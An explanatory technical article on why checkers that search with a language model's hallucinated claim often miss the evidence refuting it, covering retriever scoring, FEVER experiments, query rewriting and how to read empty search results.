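# Why searching with a hallucinated claim fails to find the evidence against it, and how rewriting the query helps

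## How a language model's claims are checked against retrieved documents

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Such output is usually called hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as content that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. A model can still hallucinate when it has a search engine. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tested a range of models in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. The strongest configuration, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

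Many developers and researchers therefore run a second program over a model's answer. It picks out the factual claims, searches for documents about each one, and judges whether the documents support it. Its judgments depend on the documents it finds, which depend on the search terms it uses.

### Kinds of hallucination

A claim is a single statement in a language model's answer that someone could check to see whether it is true. A claim is hallucinated if it is false or concerns something that does not exist.

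The most common textbook case is a wrong detail about a real thing. In *KnowHalu*, a system for detecting hallucinations, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that dates the release of "The Sound of Silence" to 1966. The song is real, but it came out in 1964. The year is the disputed detail, meaning the name, date, number or place that the checker has to verify. For a claim like this, there is usually a refuting passage somewhere, meaning one that shows the claim is false, most often by stating the correct fact. An encyclopedia article that gives the song's correct release year would refute this claim.

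Claims about invented things are harder to check. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars. Nobody writes an article about a journey that never took place, so a checker has to reason from general facts (no human has been to Mars) or from the absence of any record. An invented court case with a plausible name is much harder to dismiss than a trip to Mars.

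Some researchers also count true statements that fail to answer the question as hallucinations. Asked for the primary language of Barcelona, a model might reply "European languages". Zhang and colleagues call this a non-fabrication hallucination. It is not a hallucinated claim by the definition above, and searching for evidence against it would be pointless because it is true. Before searching, KnowHalu prompts a model to extract from the answer the specific thing the question asked for, and flags the answer if there is nothing to extract. The test data contain both kinds of error, so not all of KnowHalu's gains come from better retrieval. In one configuration with Starling-7B, a small open model, adding the extraction step raised the proportion of hallucinations caught from 52.1% to 68.1%.

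### From answer to verdict

*HALU-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual checker into claim extraction, evidence collection and claim verification. Wording the search query is part of evidence collection, but it should be a separate step.

An answer from the demonstration of FactSearch, a checker presented in July 2026 (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026), illustrates the sequence. A user asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The model replied that Jupiter is less dense, explaining that it is mostly gas while Saturn has more solid material. But the same answer gave densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, which make Jupiter nearly twice as dense.

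FactSearch first prompts a language model to split the answer into claims, in this case five, beginning with "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn". Each claim has to make sense alone, because the later steps handle it without the surrounding text. WikiChat, a chatbot that checks its own drafts against Wikipedia (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), therefore replaces pronouns and phrases such as "last year" with what they refer to. For the same reason, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows the extracting model a few neighbouring sentences. It also has the model skip advice, opinion and fiction. VERISCORE treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, though the founder, the year or the place could be the disputed detail.

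The checker then searches for evidence on each claim. FactSearch has the model write two queries per claim and sends them to SearXNG, a program that passes them on to several public search engines and gathers the results. A retriever is the component that ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match a query. The checker reads only the top-k, the k highest-ranked passages, and k is small. VeriScore uses up to ten search results, and KnowHalu uses two Wikipedia passages in its main question-answering experiments. With k set at two, the checker doesn't read a refuting passage ranked third.

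Finally, a model called the judge reads the claim together with the retrieved passages and gives a verdict. FactSearch labelled the first Jupiter claim "not factual". Three of the five claims passed, so the whole answer scored 60%.

### How a retriever ranks passages

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) splits the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. No checker can have a language model read all of them for every claim, so the retriever needs a score that takes little compute. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual formulas for two common ways of computing one.

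Keyword retrieval counts shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a passage *p* this score for a query *q*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query, and *f(t,p)* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, so a word missing from the passage adds nothing. Each repetition of a word raises the fraction by less than the one before, and the constant *k*₁ sets how quickly the fraction levels off. The constant *b* sets how strongly the fraction is corrected for the passage's length, |*p*|, relative to the average, avgdl. When a word occurs once in a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 and the word contributes its inverse document frequency (IDF).

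IDF gives rare words the most weight. One common version is the logarithm of the ratio of passages without the word to passages with it. In a collection of 21 million passages, a surname that occurs in 210 of them would have a weight of about 11.5, while a word that occurs in a tenth of them would have a weight of about 2.2. One match on the surname would then count for slightly more than five matches on words as common as the second.

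Dense retrieval can match texts that share no words. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers (768 of them in Karpukhin and colleagues' system), and training adjusts the encoder until questions land near the passages that answer them. The retriever then compares directions. With **h** standing for the vector of a text, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{\mathbf{h}_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_p}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_p\rVert}$$

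Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Karpukhin and colleagues used only its numerator, the dot product, which gives the same result when every vector has length one. Their example is the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered in a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword retriever has trouble finding that passage, but a dense retriever can place "bad guy" near "villain".

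In their 2020 tests on questions that people had typed into Google, the dense retriever put a passage containing the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, on a set of questions whose writers had the passage in front of them and so reused its vocabulary. Both approaches are still in use. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained their checker with a dense retriever, and BM25 remains a standard baseline. Fang and Mackenzie complain that commercial search engines' ranking policies are opaque, so the two formulas are only a rough guide to what Google will return.

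Both scores measure how closely a passage resembles the query. Neither has any term for whether the query is true.

### Where the claim becomes the query

The simplest way to get a query is to use the claim itself. VeriScore submits each extracted claim to Google word for word and passes the title, snippet and link of each result to the judge. WikiChat also retrieves evidence claim by claim, from Wikipedia, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as searching directly with the claim. (WikiChat also runs an earlier search, based on what the user said, to gather material for the reply.) The checker in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) still sends the model's own sentence to a search engine and reads the first ten snippets. If parts of a complicated sentence remain unsettled, it rewrites those parts as a new claim and searches with that.

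Using the claim itself as the search query requires no extra call to a language model. It also works very well when the claim is true, because a true claim tends to share names and dates with the passage that confirms it.

Other systems write the query separately. FactSearch uses two queries per claim to try to reduce confirmation bias, which here means the tendency of a single search to return mostly evidence that agrees with the claim. On 50 question-and-answer pairs, FactSearch with GPT-4 labelled 91.1% of claims correctly, against 84.1% for FacTool, a checker from 2023. This comparison doesn't show that the second query caused the difference, because the two systems also use different search engines, which Fang and Mackenzie name as the key difference in design, and the FacTool figures come from its original paper.

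*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, also writes queries for each claim it extracts. EAVer groups claims about the same person or event and writes one focused search for the group, unless the model is highly confident about every claim in it. This was mostly to reduce the number of searches. EAVer made about three per answer, while earlier checkers made between 16 and 107. A separately written query can still contain the disputed detail, as "Is Jupiter less dense than Saturn?" does for the Jupiter claim. The query "density of Jupiter and Saturn" leaves it out.

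### Verdicts and measures

Most checkers label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", a scheme that goes back to FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia. In *OpenFC* (2026), a claim is supported if the evidence directly and sufficiently confirms its core content, and refuted if the best available evidence directly contradicts that content or shows the claim to be materially false in a key respect. The label is "not enough information" if the evidence doesn't settle the claim, whether because the claim is vague or because the search found no reliable source. *OpenFC* adds a fourth label for cases where credible sources disagree. FactSearch uses only "factual" and "not factual", and VeriScore puts refuted and undecided claims under one label.

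A verdict of "not enough information" can mean either that no evidence exists or that the retriever missed it. When human raters gave this label in the evaluation of WikiChat, Semnani and colleagues checked the claim against the whole of Wikipedia to find out which.

Researchers score the search and the verdict separately. For the search, recall is the proportion of the relevant passages in a collection that are among the top k results. Karpukhin and colleagues report a similar measure, top-k accuracy, which is the proportion of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer.

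KnowHalu scores the verdicts by the share of hallucinations caught (the true positive rate) and the share of correct answers passed (the true negative rate). Both are needed because a checker that passes every answer has a perfect true negative rate but catches no hallucinations. WikiChat, running on GPT-3.5, came close to this when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to detect hallucinations. It passed 82.2% of the correct answers and caught 16.0% of the hallucinated ones. The average of the two rates is 49.1%, about what random guessing would achieve on their test set, which pairs one correct and one hallucinated answer for every question.

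Their other measure is abstention, the share of cases in which the judge returns "inconclusive". They count it separately for hallucinated and correct answers. An abstention neither flags a hallucination nor accepts a correct answer, so it lowers accuracy. A checker that can return "inconclusive" when it has no evidence can therefore score lower than one that has to guess.

Zheng and colleagues' False Support Rate is the proportion of unsupported claims that a checker wrongly accepts. On the benchmark VeriFastScore, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68.8% of unsupported claims without searching. Checkers that did search still accepted between 38% and 64%. Search probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the systems also differ in their models and training.

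Zhang and colleagues pointed out one cause of such errors in WikiChat. When a checker searches with a hallucinated claim, the query includes the false detail, which can lead the retriever away from the passage that would refute the claim.

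## How a false detail in the query diverts the search

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a few searches of Wikipedia. They take two facts, where the Peace of Westphalia was signed and who composed the *Star Wars* score, and write a true and a false version of each. They compare a specific query, which contains the disputed detail, with a general query, which leaves it out, and print the top two passages for every search.

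Diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia, the two treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, in the German cities of Osnabrück and Münster. The specific query, which contained a false location, was "Was the Peace of Westphalia signed in Peking, China?" It returned two passages about the Sino-Portuguese Treaty of Peking of 1887. The general query, "Where was the Peace of Westphalia signed?", returned the opening of the article on the Peace and a passage about the German municipality of Breitenbach. Both passages contain the names of the two cities.

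The other false version says that Christopher Nolan, a film director, composed the *Star Wars* score. Searching with it returned a list of awards for the composer Ludwig Göransson, who worked with Nolan on *Tenet*, and a passage about the series *Tales of the Jedi*, whose musicians include Nolan Markey. Neither passage, as Zhang and colleagues print it, mentions John Williams, the actual composer. The top result for the general query was the article on the soundtrack, which names Williams in its opening sentence.

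Specific queries worked well when the detail was true. Adding "Münster and Osnabrück, Germany" to the question about Westphalia produced two passages from the article on the Peace of Westphalia. Zhang and colleagues picked these searches by hand, so they show that a false detail can divert a search, but not how often it does.

### Why the Peking passages come first

Four premises explain the result:

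1. The refuting passage does not contain the false detail.
2. The retriever scores each passage by its resemblance to the whole query, false detail included.
3. Other passages match the false detail, and do so well enough to outscore the refuting passage.
4. The judge reads only the top-k passages.

If at least k passages outscore the refuting one, the judge never reads it.

Suppose a keyword retriever gives each important word in the Peking query the weight below. The weights are invented, but rarer words weigh more, as they would in a real retriever. The retriever scores a passage by adding up the full weight of each query word it contains.

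| Query word | Weight | Westphalia passage | Peking passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| peace | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Westphalia | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| signed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peking | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **8** |
| **Total without "Peking, China"** | | **6** | **1** |

The word "signed" occurs in both passages, so it can't affect their order. In general, a distracting passage *D* outscores the refuting passage *R* when

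$$\sum_{t\in q,\;t\in D,\;t\notin R} w_t \;>\; \sum_{t\in q,\;t\in R,\;t\notin D} w_t$$

where *w* is the weight of a query word *t*. The left side counts the words that only the distracting passage shares with the query, and the right side those that only the refuting passage shares. Here the left side is 7, for "Peking" and "China", and the right side is 5, for "peace" and "Westphalia". If "Westphalia" had a weight of 7 instead of 4, the Westphalia passage would win by 9 to 8. A false detail therefore does most damage when it is rarer than the true details around it.

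ColBERTv2, the retriever in Zhang and colleagues' examples, compares vectors, but it adds up scores in a similar way. It stores a vector for each small piece of a text, finds the closest match in the passage for each piece of the query, and sums those similarities. Related words count as partial matches, so a passage about a treaty in Beijing can score well on a query about a peace in Peking.

The formulas for BM25 and cosine similarity score each passage against the whole query. The small k is a design choice, and a checker that reads twenty passages is less likely to miss the refuting passage than one that reads two. Whether the refuting passage lacks the false detail depends on the claim. When the model dated "The Sound of Silence" to 1966, it gave a year that an article on the song may well contain, because a later version topped the American chart that January.

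Popular misconceptions are another exception. Many articles explain that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, and they repeat the false detail to correct it, so a specific query should find them easily. Such articles are less likely to exist for a hallucinated claim, which often appears nowhere but in the model's output.

### False claims in FEVER

Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on a large scale in *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*. They used FEVER, a dataset of claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. One false claim is "Stan Beeman is only in shows on BBC". The sentence that refutes it places Beeman in a US television series, with no mention of the BBC.

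Dong and colleagues first checked whether false claims bring in unrelated names more often than true ones. They matched the names in each claim to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked for a recorded relation between any two of them. Among claims with at least two matched names, 1,928 of 2,499 refuted claims (77%) had no directly related pair, compared with 1,404 of 2,402 supported claims (58%). Unrelated names are therefore more common in false claims, but they are also common in true ones.

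Dong and colleagues searched in two stages. The first picked 20 Wikipedia articles for each claim. In the second, a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, ranked the sentences in those articles, and the top five went to the judge. To test the ranking separately, they added any correct articles the first stage had missed.

On ordinary FEVER claims, the ranker found none of the annotated evidence for 330 of 6,666 refuted claims (5.0%) and 205 of 6,666 supported ones (3.1%). The gap is only about two percentage points, and the ranker found at least some of the evidence against the other 95% of refuted claims. False details may not explain the whole gap, because the training data contained 80,035 supported claims and only 29,775 refuted ones.

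The individual failures do look like the Peking search. For the false claim "Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows", the top five sentences included two about NBC's *The Tonight Show*, one about an NBC miniseries and one about the talk-show host Johnny Carson. The search missed the sentence about Galecki's roles in ABC and CBS sitcoms.

For a harder test, Dong and colleagues automatically generated 1,102 false claims by replacing the second name in true claims with a "sibling", another entry of the same kind in Wikidata. Recall was 0.688 on these claims, against 0.919 on the original claims. FEVER's recall is stricter than the count of misses above, because the top five must contain a complete set of evidence. The ranker found no evidence at all for 282 of the synthetic claims, about a quarter.

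This is the best sign in Dong and colleagues' results that a false name can seriously harm a search, but the comparison is imperfect. The synthetic claims all contain at least two names, while most of the original claims contain one or none that the program could match. They also don't report recall on the same claims before the swap. In a sample of 100 synthetic claims, they found 73 false, 5 true and 22 hard to judge, mostly because those 22 made little sense.

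The ranker was retrained in two ways. The first added 7,456 synthetic false claims to its training data, each paired with the evidence for the true claim it came from. The ranker could then learn that a sentence may be relevant even when it lacks one of the names in the claim. The second trained separate rankers on refuted and supported claims and merged their results by confidence. The ranker for refuted claims can learn to ignore unrelated names, while the one for supported claims can still favor close matches.

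| Ranker | Recall, original claims | Refuted claims missed | Supported claims missed | Recall, synthetic false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.919 | 330 | 205 | 0.688 |
| With synthetic claims in training | 0.924 | 308 | 171 | 0.813 |
| Two separate rankers | 0.936 | 241 | 112 | 0.767 |

Training on synthetic claims worked best on synthetic claims, partly because the false name was always the second one in both the training and test claims. The separate rankers did better on the original claims. Neither method removed the NBC sentences from the Galecki results, but both raised the refuting sentence to fourth place, so it would be included if a judge were given the top five sentences.

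The gains shrank when Dong and colleagues ran the complete system on FEVER's hidden test set without adding the correct articles. Training on synthetic claims raised recall only from 0.868 to 0.872, probably because the first stage, which retrieves the articles, has the same weakness. In the earlier test, it missed the evidence for 147 refuted claims and 82 supported ones, so the sentence ranker could not find that evidence either. A checker that relies on a commercial search engine also cannot retrain it.

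Search has improved since 2021, and newer results are consistent with the problem being mostly solvable on FEVER. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares small stores of preselected documents with full collections, where many more passages could outrank the evidence. Using a search that combines keywords and vectors, the checker correctly judged 57 of 66 FEVER claims with the small store and 56 with the full collection.

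AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, was much harder. Moving to the full collection cut correct verdicts on refuted claims from 42 to 20 out of 66, while those on supported claims fell only from 17 to 14 out of 21. A larger loss on false claims would be expected if false details divert the search. But verdicts can also go wrong for other reasons, and there were only 21 supported claims.

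### Why a matching name counts for so much

This problem can also affect dense retrievers, which compare meanings. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that these retrievers still depend heavily on exact names. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the form of a name in a passage and compared the scores. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a passage that began "Seyhun" scored higher than one that began "Houshang Seyhoun", although both contained the birth date.

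Fayyaz and colleagues report the preference as a *t*-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With their 250 pairs, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. When the query had a short name, comparing passages with a short name to passages with a long one gave values of 14.4 for Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+, two widely used retrievers. These values show that the preference is very consistent, but they don't measure its size.

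The same retrievers give higher scores to short passages, passages that repeat the name in the query, and passages with the relevant sentence near the start. Fayyaz and colleagues combined several of these biases in a test that compared two documents. When the question was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title and said the game received mixed reviews. The other contained the answer, surrounded by sentences about a town in Nigeria. Each of the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of cases.

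That test shows that a name can raise a passage's score even when the passage lacks the answer. The test is deliberately extreme, since ordinary encyclopedia articles don't switch between video games and Nigerian towns, and its questions contain no false details. But the retriever treats "Christopher Nolan" like any other name, so a passage that contains it scores higher whether or not Nolan composed anything.

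Many search systems have a language model reword the query before searching. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the biases, trying five rewriting methods with six retrievers on the paired documents from Fayyaz and colleagues. Simply asking a model to rephrase the question looked best at first, lowering the average *t*-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

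When several biases acted together, though, the rephrased questions hardly helped. With the retriever CoCoDR, the document with the answer scored higher in 3.6% of cases, up from 2.0%, and for two other retrievers the share didn't change. Searching with a hypothetical document, a passage that a model writes without looking anything up, raised CoCoDR's share to 20%.

Goyal and colleagues explain the contrast by measuring how strongly a passage's score correlates with its word overlap with the query. Across the six retrievers, the correlation was 0.43. Rephrasing increased it by 7%, while adding a hypothetical document to the original question reduced it by 36%. The *t*-statistic had fallen with rephrasing because the scores became more erratic, which makes any steady preference harder to detect.

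None of these methods is designed to remove a false name. "Was Christopher Nolan the composer of the *Star Wars* soundtrack?" is a good paraphrase, but it still contains "Christopher Nolan". The study gives little reason to expect that rewording alone would stop the name from leading the search to the wrong passages.

### Similarity search and contradictions

A false claim and its refutation are often very similar, which can help the search because a sentence that contradicts the claim in one detail may match it in all the others. *HART* (2026) relies on this similarity and searches for counter-evidence using the hallucinated fragment itself as the query. A second model then rescores each candidate together with the query, but it can't recover evidence that the first search missed.

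Similarity can't separate contradiction from agreement. *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why using a statement, its paraphrase, and a sentence that contradicts both. If training placed contradicting texts close together, the statement and the paraphrase would both lie close to the contradicting sentence, and therefore fairly close to each other, although they agree. Closeness would then have to mean contradiction for some pairs and agreement for others.

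Xu and colleagues' remedy is a second score. They reason that a contradiction should differ from the original in a few respects and match it in the rest, so they train an encoder to concentrate the difference between contradicting texts in a few coordinates of their vectors. For two vectors **h**₁ and **h**₂ with *d* coordinates, they measure this with

$$\text{Hoyer}(\mathbf{h}_1,\mathbf{h}_2)=\frac{\sqrt{d}-\dfrac{\lVert\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2\rVert_2}}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

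The Hoyer score is based on the ratio between the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates of two vectors and the ordinary length of their difference. If the vectors differ in only one coordinate, the sum and the length are equal and the score is 1. If they differ by the same amount in every coordinate, the ratio is √*d* and the score is 0. An ordinary encoder gave median scores of about 0.21 for paraphrases, contradictions and random pairs alike. After training, the median was 0.63 for contradictions and 0.28 for paraphrases. The final ranking adds a weighted Hoyer score to the cosine similarity.

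To test it, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage. One contradiction describes ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass. They searched with a paraphrase and counted the contradictions as the correct results. They measured performance with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Cosine similarity without further training scored about 0.60, and adding the Hoyer score raised this to between 0.90 and 0.98.

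A score of 0.60 fits a similarity search that finds the contradictions but ranks agreeing texts above them. If the three contradictions came directly after two agreeing paraphrases, the score would be 0.62, and after three paraphrases it would be 0.55. A judge that reads the top two passages would see only agreement, while one that reads the top ten would probably see both sides.

Xu and colleagues had planted those agreeing texts. In an ordinary collection of debate arguments, similarity search without further training scored between 0.66 and 0.73 at finding the counter-argument, because it was often the most similar text available. When they added paraphrases to this collection, the score of one retriever trained for the task fell from 0.47 with one paraphrase to 0.23 with three. Agreeing texts can crowd out the evidence against a hallucinated claim in this way only if the collection includes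 other people making the same false statement. Nobody seems to have written that the Peace of Westphalia was signed in Peking, and the passages in that search were about something else.

More recent retrievers still have trouble telling a passage from its negation. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit documents so that each one contradicted a fact it had originally supported, then compared the scores of the two versions for the same query. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two current dense retrievers did so in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

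BM25 does not account for negation, so its preference for the original must come from changes in word counts or document length, for instance when an edit removes a word that also occurs in the query. This preference is unhelpful when the original supports a false claim and the edited version refutes it, because BM25 will tend to rank the refutation lower. The edits are also imperfect. Two people reviewed 120 pairs, and one accepted the new statement as a genuine contradiction in 90% of them, the other in 78%.

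In medicine, explicit negation can help a search find evidence against a claim. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built systems to find abstracts that contradict a biomedical claim and tested them on 64 claims with known contradictions. They scored each system by averaging one divided by the rank of the first correct result, so a perfect score is 1. A plain BM25 system, with a language model to classify the results, scored 0.109. When they searched deeper and kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", BM25 scored 0.750 and a dense retriever 0.766. The filter evidently mattered more than the choice of retriever, although the deeper search may also have helped.

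Putting the negation into the query worked much worse. Sahoo and colleagues generated 25 variants of each query, such as "no effect of" followed by the claim, and the resulting system scored 0.023. They blame its complicated scoring formula and the fact that dense retrievers don't register negation. In the official evaluation on the full medical database of some 30 million documents, human assessors put even the filtered BM25 system's precision on contradictions at only 5%.

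A negation filter would also be wrong for most hallucinated details. The passage that refutes the Peking claim gives Osnabrück and Münster as the signing places. Its writer had no reason to add that the signing did not take place in Peking, so the filter would discard the passage.

### Near errors and absent details

The false details so far have been far from the truth, but a language model may also make a near error, such as "Joy Williams" for John Williams. The refuting passage then contains half of the false name. In the simple word-weight model, a passage about some other Joy Williams gains an advantage only from "Joy", while the article on the soundtrack gains one from "composed", "score", "Star" and "Wars". The wrong passage would rank higher only if "Joy" outweighed those four words together. In this model, near errors in a name should therefore divert the search much less often than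 a completely different name.

Zhang and colleagues use this example in their instructions to the model, and both passages they show are about the music of *Star Wars*. This doesn't confirm the prediction, because they combined the results of the specific and general queries, and the general query could have found both passages on its own.

A dense retriever can also fail to match names that are spelled similarly. When Fayyaz and colleagues traced which words contributed to a retriever's score, "Esteban Gomez" in one text failed to match "Estevao Gomes" in the other, although both names refer to the same explorer. A false detail can also be the same type of thing as the true one but be worded differently. When Dong and colleagues swapped in siblings, which are plausible replacements of the same type, the ranker missed the evidence for a quarter of those claims. If a claim names the wrong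 television network, articles about that network's programmes and actors can compete with the right article.

By contrast, a false detail does no harm to a BM25 search if its words appear nowhere in the collection. For example, a company might check its chatbot's answers against its own manuals, which mention neither Peking nor Christopher Nolan. BM25 adds nothing to a passage's score for query words the passage lacks, so it ranks the manuals' passages as if the false detail had not been in the query.

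In dense retrieval, a false detail can shift the query's vector even if no passage mentions it. For example, "Peking" might move a query towards passages about Asia or diplomacy. How much this affects the search depends on the encoder and the passages in the collection.

Zhang and colleagues' tests on news summaries come close to this situation, because the search covers only the summarized article, cut into short passages. Leaving the disputed detail out of the query did not improve average accuracy in these tests. That fits the argument, since a single article has few passages on other subjects. However, accuracy also depends on how the judge interprets the retrieved passages.

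## What misleading evidence and missing evidence do to the verdict

When a search misses the refuting passage, the judge may receive passages on another subject, passages that seem to support the claim, or nothing relevant.

The Peking search returned two passages about the 1887 treaty, which is the wrong subject. Neither bears on the claim, so the right verdict is "not enough information". A careless judge could take the Treaty of Peking as confirmation, or take the lack of any mention of Westphalia as refutation.

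*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* offers some evidence that judges do give a verdict in this situation. Replacing small stores of evidence with full collections lowered the checker's accuracy by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. On the Wikipedia datasets, the loss came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information". A collection of about twenty million passages will nearly always include something close to a claim, and the judge may have read too much into it. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may also have been right, if the full collection held evidence that the annotators had missed.

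Passages that seem to support a false claim do the most harm, because the user sees the claim marked "supported", with sources attached. If many people believe the falsehood, the passages may repeat it. If the claim is hallucinated, the passages are more likely to be true statements about something similar. For example, someone reading quickly could mistake a passage about Ludwig Göransson's music for a Christopher Nolan film for evidence that Nolan contributed to film scores.

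If the search finds nothing relevant, the judge should abstain, but it may answer from memory instead. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) attributes this partly to training. Developers usually train judges on claims paired with complete evidence, so the training doesn't penalise a judge for giving the same verdict without the evidence. The paper proposes training the judge on each claim with and without its evidence, and penalising it if it repeats the verdict when the evidence is missing.

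### How much an empty search tells

A verdict of "no support found" describes only the search and does not mean the claim was refuted. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) likewise treats whether a claim is true and whether the evidence is sufficient as separate questions, since true and false claims alike may lack evidence. An empty search can still make a claim more likely to be false, by an amount that depends on how often the same search would have found support if the claim were true.

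Suppose that 20% of a model's claims are false, and that the search finds no support for 95% of the false ones. Let *r* be the share of true claims for which it does find support. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{no support})=\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\,(1-r)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

| | Good search (*r* = 90%) | Poor search (*r* = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims with no support found | 190 | 190 |
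| True claims with no support found | 80 | 480 |
| Probability that a claim with no support is false | 70% | 28% |

The same empty result raises the probability of falsehood from 20% to 70% with the good search, but only to 28% with the poor one. An empty result makes the claim more likely false than true once *r* passes about 76%. Even with the good search, a checker that marked every unsupported claim "refuted" would mislabel about 80 of 270.

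Specific queries have an advantage here because they work well on true claims, so *r* is high and finding no support is stronger evidence against the claim. A general query is still better for finding the correct fact. When a search finds nothing, repeating it in nearly the same words adds little evidence, because the new search will probably fail for the same reason.

*r* varies with the subject. A search will find support for almost any true claim about *Star Wars* but for very few about a village council, so a single average *r* for a whole checker would be misleading. Developers could estimate *r* for each kind of claim by running the search on claims they already know to be true.

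Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set a stricter standard for answering "no". The source must be complete, and its scope must include everything the question asks about. Their example asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. An index of every title at the conference can settle that. A complete index of the main track can't, because the question covers all tracks, and the top 20 results of a keyword search can't, because they are only a partial list. A checker's top-k passages are always a partial list too, so by this standard an empty search never refutes a claim.

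Language models often answer "no" when the evidence is incomplete and the correct answer is "unknown". Min and colleagues gave three fairly small models 5,000 examples in which nothing supported the fact in question. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" on incomplete evidence in 37% of cases (Qwen3.5-9B), 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 76% (Gemma-4-12B). Stating the rule for when to answer "unknown" and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut these figures to 28%, 12% and 25%. In the hardest cases, only the type of source indicated that a list was partial, and the models correctly answered "unknown" at most 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts.

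### Whether silence should count against a claim

Some checkers separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones, and others merge them. Song and colleagues asked people to judge 320 claims against the search results that VeriScore found. The raters marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because there were so few contradictions, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported".

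The merger suits VeriScore's purpose of measuring how much of an answer has support, because a claim without support earns no credit, whatever the reason. But the merged label is weak evidence that a claim is false, since only 9 of the 144 claims with that label (6%) had evidence against them. Some of the others were too vague to check, such as the claim that a journal had published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019, which didn't identify the review. More of the 144 may have been false, because VeriScore searches with the claim itself, and false details may have kept refuting passages out of the results.

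Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, label refuted claims separately from claims with insufficient evidence. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against outside sources. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. Merging the last two labels would have hidden that insufficient evidence, rather than contrary evidence, accounted for nearly all the unsupported claims.

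Their search used only the name of the article's subject, so no false detail in a claim could divert it. Refutations were still rare, so diverted searches can't be the only reason checkers find so few refuting passages. Often the reference work just doesn't mention the point.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), Ai, Wu and colleagues count a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds no support for it. They argue that the burden of proof is on the claim, so it shouldn't be accepted until evidence establishes it, much as a statistician keeps the null hypothesis until the data justify rejecting it. They use "refuted" to mean that the evidence doesn't warrant accepting the claim, and say explicitly that it doesn't mean the claim is false. This definition suits the curator of a scientific database, who has to decide whether to keep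 an entry.

It suits other readers less well, since most people will take "refuted" to mean "false". The statistical analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a test that fails to reject the null hypothesis hasn't shown the hypothesis to be true. The approach also depends on the search being thorough, as Ai and colleagues' own results show.

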